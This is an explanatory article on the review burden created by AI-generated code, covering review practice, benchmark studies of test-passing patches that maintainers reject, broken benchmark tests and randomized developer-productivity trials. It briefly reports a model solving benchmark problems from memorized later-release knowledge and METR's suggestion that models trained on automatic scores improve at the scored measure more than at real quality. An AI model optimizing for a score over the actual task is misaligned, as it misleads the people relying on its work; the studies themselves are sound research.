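# Review burden and unchecked acceptance of AI-generated code

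## What code review is and how AI tools change it

Code review is the inspection of a proposed software change by someone other than its author before the change is merged into the project's shared code. Since 2022, AI tools have written a growing share of the code, first single lines and later whole changes, while people have mostly kept the job of deciding what to accept. Review burden is the work involved in making those decisions. Unchecked acceptance is the merging of code that nobody has examined.

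### From edit to merge

Suppose an online shop refunds the delivery charge twice when a customer cancels an order. Someone reports the bug in the project's issue tracker, a shared list of tasks, and a developer takes it on. She creates a branch, a separate line of work where her edits don't affect anyone else, and changes eight lines of the refund code. She records the edits as a commit, which groups them under a short description so that she or a colleague can undo them together later. When the fix seems ready, she opens a pull request (PR) to submit the changes for others to review before they are added to the shared codebase.

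Automated tests usually run at this point. A test suite is a set of programs that run the code and compare its behaviour with what the developers expect. One of them might cancel a sample order and check the sum refunded. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that at Google the checks typically start automatically, the results appear next to the code in the review tool, and developers must explicitly override a failure to go ahead.

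In code review, a colleague reads the diff, which shows the new lines against the old ones, and comments on particular lines. The author replies or revises, and the reviewer looks again. A human review with at least one written comment is a substantive review, and one that approves the change without comment is a silent approval. A silent approval can follow careful reading or no reading at all, and the project's records look the same in both cases.

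Once the reviewer approves, someone merges the pull request, which adds its changes to the shared codebase. Authors and reviewers can also close a pull request without merging it. The team later packages merged changes into a release, a numbered version of the software. If the refund fix breaks gift cards, the team can merge a revert, a change that undoes the earlier one. A revert is fairly good evidence that reviewers missed a problem. The lack of a revert is weaker evidence that they didn't miss one, since teams often repair a fault with a further change.

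### What review achieved before AI tools

People review code for several reasons. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists finding defects, improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership. Reviewers also keep a codebase consistent in design and style. At Google, review also assigns responsibility, because an owner of the affected code has to approve the change. An early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the aim was to force developers to write code that others could understand, so finding bugs was not the main reason Google adopted it.

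Most developers expect review to catch defects, but it catches fewer than they expect. Bacchelli and Bird studied review at Microsoft for their 2013 paper, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They observed and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. In the survey, 44% of the programmers gave finding defects as their main reason for review. Only 14% of the comments concerned defects, while 29% concerned improvements such as making code more readable or removing unused code. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 were about logic errors, typically simple ones such as a wrong condition, and 5 were about security.

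These are counts of comments, so they don't measure how many defects reviewers missed, and one comment on a security hole may matter as much as fifty on variable names. The interviews still give a reason to take the gap seriously. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that their main difficulty was understanding the change, above all why the author had made it. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which respondents described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle faults. Reviewers often asked the author in person, which only helps if the author knows why the code looks as it does.

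Google's practice was lighter than Microsoft's. Sadowski and colleagues analysed logs of about 9 million reviewed changes from January 2014 to July 2016, interviewed 12 employees and received 44 survey responses. The median change modified 24 lines, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. The median number of reviewers was one. Developers waited a median of under an hour for a first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one. The whole process took a median of under four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 20 hours in earlier research on AMD, Microsoft and the Chrome OS project. Developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

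All 44 respondents considered code review at Google valuable, but only two said the comments on their latest change had found a bug. Reviewers approved most changes without comment. Silent approval was therefore common at a company with strict review standards years before coding agents existed. A high rate of silent approval among AI-written pull requests proves little unless it is compared with the rate for similar changes written by people.

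Elapsed time is also a poor measure of attention, because it includes the time a pull request waits in a queue as well as the time somebody spends reading it. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) examined 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and found no relationship between the size of a pull request and the time it took to merge.

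### Where the 200-to-400-line rule comes from

Guides to code review often advise reading no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The usual source is a study at Cisco Systems that ended in May 2006. Cisco's developers reviewed code in Code Collaborator, a tool sold by Smart Bear Software, which also analyzed the results. Smart Bear's summary on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, covers 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. It calls 200 lines "a good limit" and 400 "the absolute maximum" because reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change exceeded 200.

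The summary doesn't describe the statistical methods or how the study handled controls. It refers readers to a book, *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, by Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that the reviews dealt with production code and involved no meetings or printouts. This realism is the study's main strength, but it also means that developers reviewed whatever came in, so small and large changes may have differed in many ways besides size.

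Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a reader's account of the book chapter, describes how the analysts counted defects. They did not trust the defect records in the tool's database, so they drew 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. They defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review, which includes much more than bugs. They found no defects in 61% of the sampled reviews.

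Conley also points to a result that weakens the case for the threshold: reviewers found defects at a roughly steady hourly rate, about 15 an hour by the study's own rule of thumb, whatever the size of the change. A reviewer who stops after an hour and 15 defects has found 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change, but only 15 per thousand in a 1,000-line change. The measure falls smoothly as the same number of defects is spread over more code, with no sudden drop at 200 or 400 lines. The data fit a limit on the reviewer's time better than a limit on the number of lines.

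The same range is conventional in formal inspections, an older and heavier form of review built around meetings. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives 200 to 400 lines as typical for one inspection, with a limit of two hours, but notes that experimenters had not varied the amount systematically. Researchers had studied pace more. In one set of inspections from 1991, inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when working at 150 lines an hour, compared with 0.8% at 750 lines an hour. Part of that difference may be because reviewers who find more errors slow down to record them.

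Other research also supports keeping changes small. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites several earlier studies in which review worked better on smaller changes, and describes projects that made engineers split anything above 20 to 30 lines. Kudrjavets and colleagues report that Google's guidance treats 100 lines as reasonable and 1,000 as too large. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) links size to the likelihood of bugs that review misses, but suggests that mid-sized pull requests may do best because very small ones lack context that the reviewer needs. The evidence for keeping changes modest is therefore decent, but the specific limit of 400 lines rests on one vendor's observational study. Splitting an agent's 4,000-line change into ten pieces of 400 also does not reduce the hours needed to read it.

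### Three generations of tools

AI tools have made the pieces of work that a person has to check larger. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) divides the tools into autocomplete, synchronous agents and asynchronous agents. The last two are coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and carry out a programming task over many steps. Synchronous agents work interactively, and asynchronous agents work autonomously.

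Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests code as the developer types. In the refund example, she begins the line that subtracts the delivery charge, the tool suggests the rest, and she either keeps the suggestion or continues typing. The acceptance rate is the share of suggestions that developers keep. The developer judges a line or a short block when she knows best what it should do. She then opens the pull request herself, and a colleague reviews it as before.

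Interactive coding agents have spread since early 2025. A developer describes a bug in a sentence or two, and a tool such as Cursor or Claude Code searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. She watches, approves or rejects the proposed edits, and remains responsible for adding them to the codebase. She now has to check a set of edits, some perhaps in files she has never opened, and they can arrive faster than she would have written them. She can also accept them without reading them, and building software this way is known as vibe coding.

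A developer doesn't have to be present while an autonomous agent works. GitHub introduced one such agent on May 19, 2025. The developer assigns it an issue, and the agent edits the code on a remote machine, runs the tests, submits a draft pull request and notifies her. She then has to judge the entire pull request, including whether it solves the right problem. Demirer and colleagues point out that there is no sharp line between autonomous agents and those that work with the developer present, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way and much depends on how closely the developer supervises them.

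When an agent writes a pull request, fewer people may see the code. A developer who writes a change herself understands it from having written it, and a reviewer then gives it a second look. With an agent, the developer who assigned the task may be the first person to read the change. If the project treats the agent as the author, that developer's approval alone satisfies the rule that someone other than the author must review. The change can then be merged after only one person has read it, and nobody can draw on having written it to explain why it was made this way, the question that troubled Microsoft's reviewers most.

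Demirer and colleagues put the dependence on human checking into a formula. At any stage where an AI tool produces work that needs review, the useful output is

*e* = min(*a*, *φh*)

where *a* is the amount the tool generates, *h* is the time people spend reviewing it, and *φ* is the amount they can review per unit of time. If a developer can properly check 200 lines an hour and has three hours, *φh* is 600 lines. An agent that generates 5,000 lines is then worth no more than one that generates 600. Two things raise the ceiling: more hours of review, or code that takes less effort to check. With autocomplete the formula does not apply, because in the model the tool only makes the developer's own writing faster. With interactive agents it covers lines and files, and with autonomous agents it extends to commits and pull requests.

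The model's weak point is that it counts the other 4,400 lines, which nobody reviewed, as no output. A real team can merge those lines anyway, and they may work, or seem to for months. A shortage of review time can therefore lead to a queue of waiting pull requests or to merged code that nobody read, and only the queue is easy to measure.

### How much code AI writes

Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Both companies reported their own figures, and both sell AI coding tools.

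The two percentages measure different things, since new code is not always merged, but the choice of unit matters more. If an agent opens one pull request of 900 lines and people open nine of 10 lines each, AI has written 91% of the lines and 10% of the pull requests. The percentage also depends on how a company counts lines that a tool suggested and a developer half rewrote, and on whether it includes tests and configuration files. Even before AI assistants, some code was machine-generated. Sadowski and colleagues noted that Google's largest changes often contained code produced by ordinary programs, which a company could count as AI-written, count as human-written, or leave out.

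A share of this kind also doesn't measure how much the code mattered, how long it lasted before someone replaced it, or who reviewed it. A share of merged code at least counts only changes that passed whatever checks the company requires. But a company could report 80% whether its engineers read every line the tools produced or hardly any.

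## Why software should be easy to check, and how far passing tests settles the matter

A team that can't spend more hours on review can try to check more code per hour, and automated tests are the obvious way to do that. A developer who trusted her tests completely wouldn't need to read an agent's 5,000 lines of code. Researchers have measured how reliable real tests are by comparing their results with experts' judgements.

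### The best case for delegated work

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, take far longer to do than to check. The same can be true of writing code if somebody has prepared tests with ample coverage, since those tests can then check any number of attempts within seconds. Wei is less optimistic about code without such tests. He calls reading code for correctness tedious and says that following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one.

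In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy argues that training improves AI fastest at tasks where a system can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. He counts code and mathematics among them. That would help explain why AI tools took over so much programming so early.

In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) finds it much harder to judge an AI tool's work on an essay or a lawsuit than on code, which he says is "obviously right or wrong", apart from a few subtle bugs. Coding agents also now run and test their own code, which users once had to do themselves.

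Software has other advantages besides tests. Developers record every change and can undo it, and most teams already have experienced reviewers and a review routine. Haldar adds in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that developers have described their testing, debugging and review practices online in great detail, so agents learn those habits from their training data. He sees far less public material of this kind in fields such as drug discovery. Undoing a change doesn't always reverse its effects, though. Restoring a shop's old refund code doesn't recover money the shop has already paid out.

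If people fall behind on checking AI output in software, they will probably find it harder to keep up in fields that have no tests and no easy way to undo a mistake. Willison calls software engineers a bellwether for other information workers. AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* argues that checking the work and being accountable for it remain a bottleneck in software, where AI has advanced furthest, and predicts a similar pattern in most knowledge work.

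A weakness in the inference is that software also has an unusual amount of new output to check. A law firm whose AI tool drafts ten contracts a week may manage to read all of them, even though no test exists for a contract. And if success in software turned out to depend on tests, fields that lack them would have little reason to expect the same success.

### What tests leave out

A test covers a case that someone thought of. The shop's refund test would still pass if the code mishandled orders paid partly with a gift card. Wide use doesn't always expose such gaps. The blogger fffej, in *Software Engineering is dead (again)*, recalls a standard search routine that reached millions of developers and for nine years contained a bug in a single line that calculated a midpoint.

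Tests of what a program does also reveal little about how hard the code will be to change, how an attacker might misuse it, or whether anyone wanted the change. An agent often writes the tests along with the code, so one misunderstanding can end up in both. If it wrongly assumes that a shop keeps the delivery charge when a customer cancels late, it can write code that keeps the charge and a test that expects this, and the test will pass.

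Willison says he can now produce a software library in about an hour, with documentation and tests that would once have taken him weeks. He thinks the library is probably good, but he doesn't trust it, mainly because he hasn't used it yet. Thorough tests used to be a sign that the author had spent time on a project, but an agent can now write them without anyone spending that time.

### A change that passes and still isn't ready

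METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives a real example. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an agent a request from stdlib, a large open-source JavaScript library, for a function that extracts part of a text by counting characters as a reader sees them. Computers store some characters, such as the family emoji, as several joined symbols, so a simple cut can split one. A human developer had already written the function and 26 tests, which cover Hindi and Chinese text, positions counted from the end, and emoji with different skin tones.

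The agent never saw those tests, but its function passed them, and METR judged that the function did the same job as the human version. METR still considered the pull request unfit to merge. The agent had written its own code for counting characters, although the library already had a function for that, and had added checks that the function didn't need. It also hadn't written adequate tests or documentation, and its formatting didn't meet the project's standards. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 15 minutes.

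These problems would trouble the maintainers, the developers who look after a project and decide what goes into it, but not someone who used the function today. If the maintainers later change how the library counts characters, they have to find a second copy of the counting code. Unless someone adds the missing tests, a later edit could break the function without warning.

On another stdlib task, the request was for a function that applies a given operation to each item in a list. The agent's function skipped empty positions and returned the list afterwards, while the human version visited every position and returned nothing. None of the six tests covered either difference, and METR couldn't tell from the request which behaviour was right. Someone who knew the project would have had to decide that before more tests could help.

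### METR's first comparison

METR used 18 tasks for this comparison, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' own maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and passed the human-written tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

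METR staff then manually reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of the attempts had passed the tests, but METR considered none of the 15 ready to merge. Every attempt had at least three of the five kinds of problem the staff looked for.

| Problem found | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Inadequate tests | 10 | 4 |
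| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems | 7 | 2 |

The tests separated working code from broken code fairly well. On documentation, formatting and other qualities, the changes that passed were not clearly better than those that failed, although four changes are too few to support a firm conclusion. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change ready to merge, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. It described these estimates as very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original code.

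The result also reflects the test conditions, since the agent had basic tools and a single attempt to meet the strict standards of two large projects. A developer could have asked the agent to add the missing documentation. A script for personal use may not need any.

METR suggests an explanation that follows from Karpathy's point about training. Models trained on automatically scored tasks may improve faster at whatever the scores measure than at everything else, in which case test results would overstate the code's overall quality. The comparison didn't test this explanation, and METR did see agents make partial progress on documentation and similar work.

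### What maintainers thought of code that had passed

METR recruited actual maintainers for a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark, or standard set of problems for comparing models. Each of the 500 problems comes from an issue that developers had already resolved in an open-source Python project. The model receives a description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, or proposed edit. Hidden tests then check whether the patch resolves the issue and whether the rest of the code still works.

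The problems in SWE-bench Verified are mostly small. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* classes 196 of them as fixes that take less than 15 minutes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, say the benchmark is limited by its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

Four maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

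The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had once accepted all of them. Many of the rejections seem to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. Expert judgement is a noisy standard, and without the human patches for comparison, all of that noise would have counted against the AI tools.

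METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for the noise.

The study put the AI patches at a disadvantage in some ways. The human patches were finished work, usually revised after feedback, while each model had one attempt. Maintainers may also have recognised code that was already in their project, which would have raised the 68%. But METR also favoured the AI patches by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The gap was 18 points at scikit-learn, 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer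 each, so the difference between them may come from the reviewers as much as from the projects.

The maintainers gave a main reason for rejecting each patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Each of these reasons applied to some patches that had passed the tests, so the tests had missed faults in how the code worked as well as in how it was written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, poor quality was more often the only objection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

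METR also used the scores to estimate the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes half the time, measured by the time a person needs. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the difference is large, but not confident in the exact numbers because the benchmark has few long problems.

Maintainers accepted about half the passing patches in this study and none of the 15 in the earlier one, but the studies differed in several ways. The human patches in this sample changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier comparison. Most of the models were also newer, and the maintainers didn't count missing tests against a patch, a fault in every passing change METR had reviewed earlier. The two studies therefore can't show whether tests become a poorer guide as changes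 grow, which matters most to a team whose agents submit thousands of lines at a time.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail a change that does exactly what the request asked for. OpenAI looked for this error in the same benchmark and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one.

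They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. One task, for example, was to make a diagram tool read the type information in Python code. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For one problem in SymPy, a mathematics library, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests covered all three, but the model received a description of only one.

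The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model had trouble with them. OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, and there may be more among the 362 it didn't audit. Three experts had screened each of the 1,699 candidates for this kind of fault before OpenAI settled on the 500, so even 16% is striking.

OpenAI's figure seems to conflict with a check in METR's 2026 study, in which maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch wrongly rejected in only one of 27 problems. But METR's sample was small and not random, and it covered problems of ordinary difficulty. METR also checked whether particular failed patches were correct, while OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a correct patch. OpenAI's method can therefore count a faulty test that METR's check would miss because the patches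 it reviewed were wrong anyway.

Passing tests can also mislead because the model may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recall specific details of some benchmark problems or their solutions, which is evidence that those problems were in their training data. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning used knowledge of a later release of the software, including an option that the tests required but the problem description didn't. This is less of a concern for a company's new private code than for a public benchmark.

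OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Later in 2026, it withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In eight months, leading models, which OpenAI doesn't name, had gone from passing 23.3% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to 80.3%. An automatic filter examined the tasks and the models' attempts and marked 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents built on Codex then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 (27% of the public tasks) as broken. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task separately and classed 249 (34%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

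"Broken" here includes tests that are too lenient as well as too strict. For 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the request, so an incomplete fix could pass. In the agent-led review, the figure was only 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, and it suggests some caution about using AI agents to find gaps in a test suite.

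OpenAI had a commercial interest in the question, since strict tests lowered the scores of its own models. But its examples are specific enough for others to check, and the second audit overturned the company's own advice. Outside a benchmark, a developer whose good change wrongly fails a test sees the failure and loses time finding out why, but if a test wrongly passes a bad change, nothing prompts anyone to investigate.

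### Newer models

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of METR's comparison using models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* noted that much of the recent enthusiasm for coding agents concerned newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5. Willison says agents improved markedly in November 2025, from writing code that mostly worked to writing code that did what he asked almost all of the time. Joel Becker, one of METR's researchers on the study, wrote on X that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

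METR's data can't confirm that the gap was closing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but that estimate is uncertain. The difference falls to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error, when METR includes only models that were the best available when released. The blog Entropic Thoughts reanalysed the data and found that a flat acceptance rate fitted the later models better than a rising one. It concluded that models had not become better at programming for over a year, but five models are too few to support that conclusion. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reader's response to the post, also objects that the five were not consistently their makers' flagship models.

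The closest things to a replication come from companies with products to sell. *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, built with more than 20 open-source maintainers, who spent about 40 hours on each task. Cognition claims a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's and reports that even the most capable models struggled. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the main score is an average over five attempts, each graded against a weighted list of criteria and given zero if it fails any essential one. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 40% of the changes.

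Snorkel AI (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had tied for first place on its Senior SWE-Bench. Each achieved what Snorkel calls a "tasteful solve" on 33 tasks, or 34.7% of the total. All three succeeded on only 13 tasks, while at least one succeeded on 55. Models with identical scores can thus fail on quite different tasks, and a reviewer can't tell from the score which of a model's changes need a closer look.

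## Randomized trials of developers working with AI tools

Benchmarks score code that a model wrote alone. At work, a developer also has to write the prompt, wait, read the result, and repair or discard it, so a tool that writes good code can still slow her down. Several research groups have measured the net effect by randomly assigning developers to work with or without AI, then comparing how long the work took or how much they finished.

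Random assignment matters because developers otherwise choose which tasks to do with AI. Suppose a developer uses the tool for routine tasks and writes the difficult ones herself. Her AI tasks will take less time even if the tool doesn't help. Random assignment puts similar numbers of easy and difficult tasks in each group, so any large difference in time is probably due to AI. It doesn't make her tasks typical of other developers' work, though. The comparison is also reliable only if she does the tasks regardless of how they are assigned, a condition that later caused METR a good deal of trouble.

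### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks that averaged two hours each. The developers worked on open-source projects that were about ten years old on average and contained more than 1.1 million lines of code. They had contributed to these projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

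Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. After receiving the estimates, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When METR allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens, submitted a pull request in the usual way, and reported the time they had spent before and after its review.

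Because developers defined the tasks before random assignment, METR could compare how long the same kind of work took with and without AI. Counts of lines or pull requests are less reliable, since a developer with an AI tool may write longer code or split work into more pull requests without getting more done.

METR measured the effect as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

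A value of −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time. The raw averages gave 0.34, but by chance the tasks in the AI group were slightly longer to begin with. The developers had estimated that those tasks would take 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. METR therefore corrected for expected difficulty with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β*·*AI* + *δ* log *F* + *ε*

*T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's advance estimate of how long the task would take without AI, and *ε* is the variation the other terms don't explain. The effect of AI is *S* = e^*β* − 1 = 0.19, meaning tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

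Almost nobody had expected this. METR had also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and the result are:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 80 |
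| Measured result | 119 (interval 102 to 139) |

The developers thought AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, when it had lengthened them by 19%. Their forecasts still tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 whether or not they used AI. But a developer does each task only once, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some participants also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% continued using Cursor after the trial. They may have mistaken easier work for faster work, or knowingly accepted a slower pace because the work was easier.

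### Where the time went

METR staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, in steps of about ten seconds. After discarding recordings with technical faults, cheating or large discrepancies in the reported time, they analysed 74 tasks, 44 of them with AI allowed. When AI was allowed, developers spent smaller shares of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time prompting the tool, waiting for it and reviewing its output, and were idle somewhat more often.

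Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time and waiting took about 4%, or roughly 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task. Checking alone doesn't account for the slowdown, because developers also saved time on writing and searching. The 9% may understate the work of checking, because METR labeled testing and debugging separately, and time spent finding out why the AI's code failed may have gone there.

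Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions they received in Cursor, and they often spent time reading, testing or editing a suggestion before rejecting it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code himself. All the developers said they had to modify the AI-generated code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

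In the same survey, 75% said they read every line the AI wrote. METR therefore mostly timed developers who checked the AI's code, on projects whose maintainers would have sent careless work back. A developer who submitted the first version that ran might have finished sooner, but the trial provides little evidence about this.

### Why these developers slowed down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers expected too much of AI and so may have used it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, the tools were unreliable, and much of what a contributor needed to know wasn't written down. One developer said a particular line was necessary because of an unusual case of backward compatibility that the AI had no information about, and that this was very hard to explain to the model.

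In the trial, AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of task they had often done before, and less on those for which they needed to look things up. One participant, new to a feature of the version-control system, estimated that a task involving it would have taken three hours longer without AI. AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks for which they had forecast the greatest time savings, which suggests they had some sense of where the tools would help. The trial was too small for firm conclusions about such subgroups, and Becker and colleagues present these explanations as suggestive.

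A common objection is that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, although 93% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT. METR gave them basic training and saw no clear improvement during their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The paper reports a speedup of roughly 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience, but a second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. He had slowed down, and adding his tasks brings the estimate for that group to about zero.

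The main result held up in most of METR's checks. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% when measured from recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' own reports. It was 21% among developers who completed all the tasks they had committed to. METR found three uses of AI in 54 recordings of tasks where it had forbidden AI, too few to change the result much. It is less certain whether the result applies to other developers, because the sample was only 16, of whom 12 slowed down.

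### Trials that found speedups

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot shortly before its general release. They recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a toy web server in JavaScript that reads a request as text and returns the right response. Participants could see the 12 automated tests that their program had to pass. They earned more for finishing faster, from $20 for taking over two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within 30 minutes.

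Developers with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes, compared with 161 minutes for those without it, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished both the task and the survey. Slow developers may have been more likely to give up in one group than in the other, and random assignment can't correct for that. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

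Participants in this trial estimated that Copilot raised productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. Developers can therefore misjudge the effect of AI in either direction. If they report large time savings in a survey, the true savings could be smaller or larger, and readers can't tell which from the answers alone.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) used a harder task, asking 96 Google engineers to extend a logging service in code they had not seen before. The starting code had 474 lines in ten files, and the engineers had to edit it, update the build and test files, and make all the tests pass. Half of them could use three of Google's internal AI tools, which completed code, adjusted pasted code and turned written instructions into code.

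The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and those without it averaged 114, a difference of 16%. After adjusting for seniority and coding habits, Paradis and colleagues estimated a 21% reduction in time. The interval around that estimate runs from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, though their unadjusted comparison was statistically significant. The trial is moderate evidence of a speedup but weak evidence of its size. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that Google was evaluating its own tools.

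Some smaller trials also used exercises. In one at ANZ Bank, about 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python, and those with an AI assistant finished 42.3% faster on average, according to *Echoes of AI* (2025).

### Three experiments on ordinary work

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) followed developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. In experiments that began in 2022 and 2023, the companies gave randomly chosen developers or teams access to Copilot before the rest. The study counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

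At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers with access to Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails raised this to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues compared the groups with and without early access, rather than users with non-users, because developers who chose to use the tool may differ from those who didn't. They then scaled up the difference to account for people who never used Copilot. For example, if access raises a group's average output by 10% and 40% of the group use the tool, the gain per user is 25%. The method assumes that access has no effect on people who don't use Copilot.

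Across the three companies, Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result, a 27% increase, was statistically significant on its own. The estimates for Accenture (18%) and the third company (54%) were very uncertain. Cui and colleagues excluded a second Accenture experiment because it lacked data on who used Copilot. Accenture had abandoned that experiment after large layoffs. Its estimate was negative, and including it lowers the overall figure to 21%. The paper has since appeared in *Management Science* as *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, with the 26% figure unchanged.

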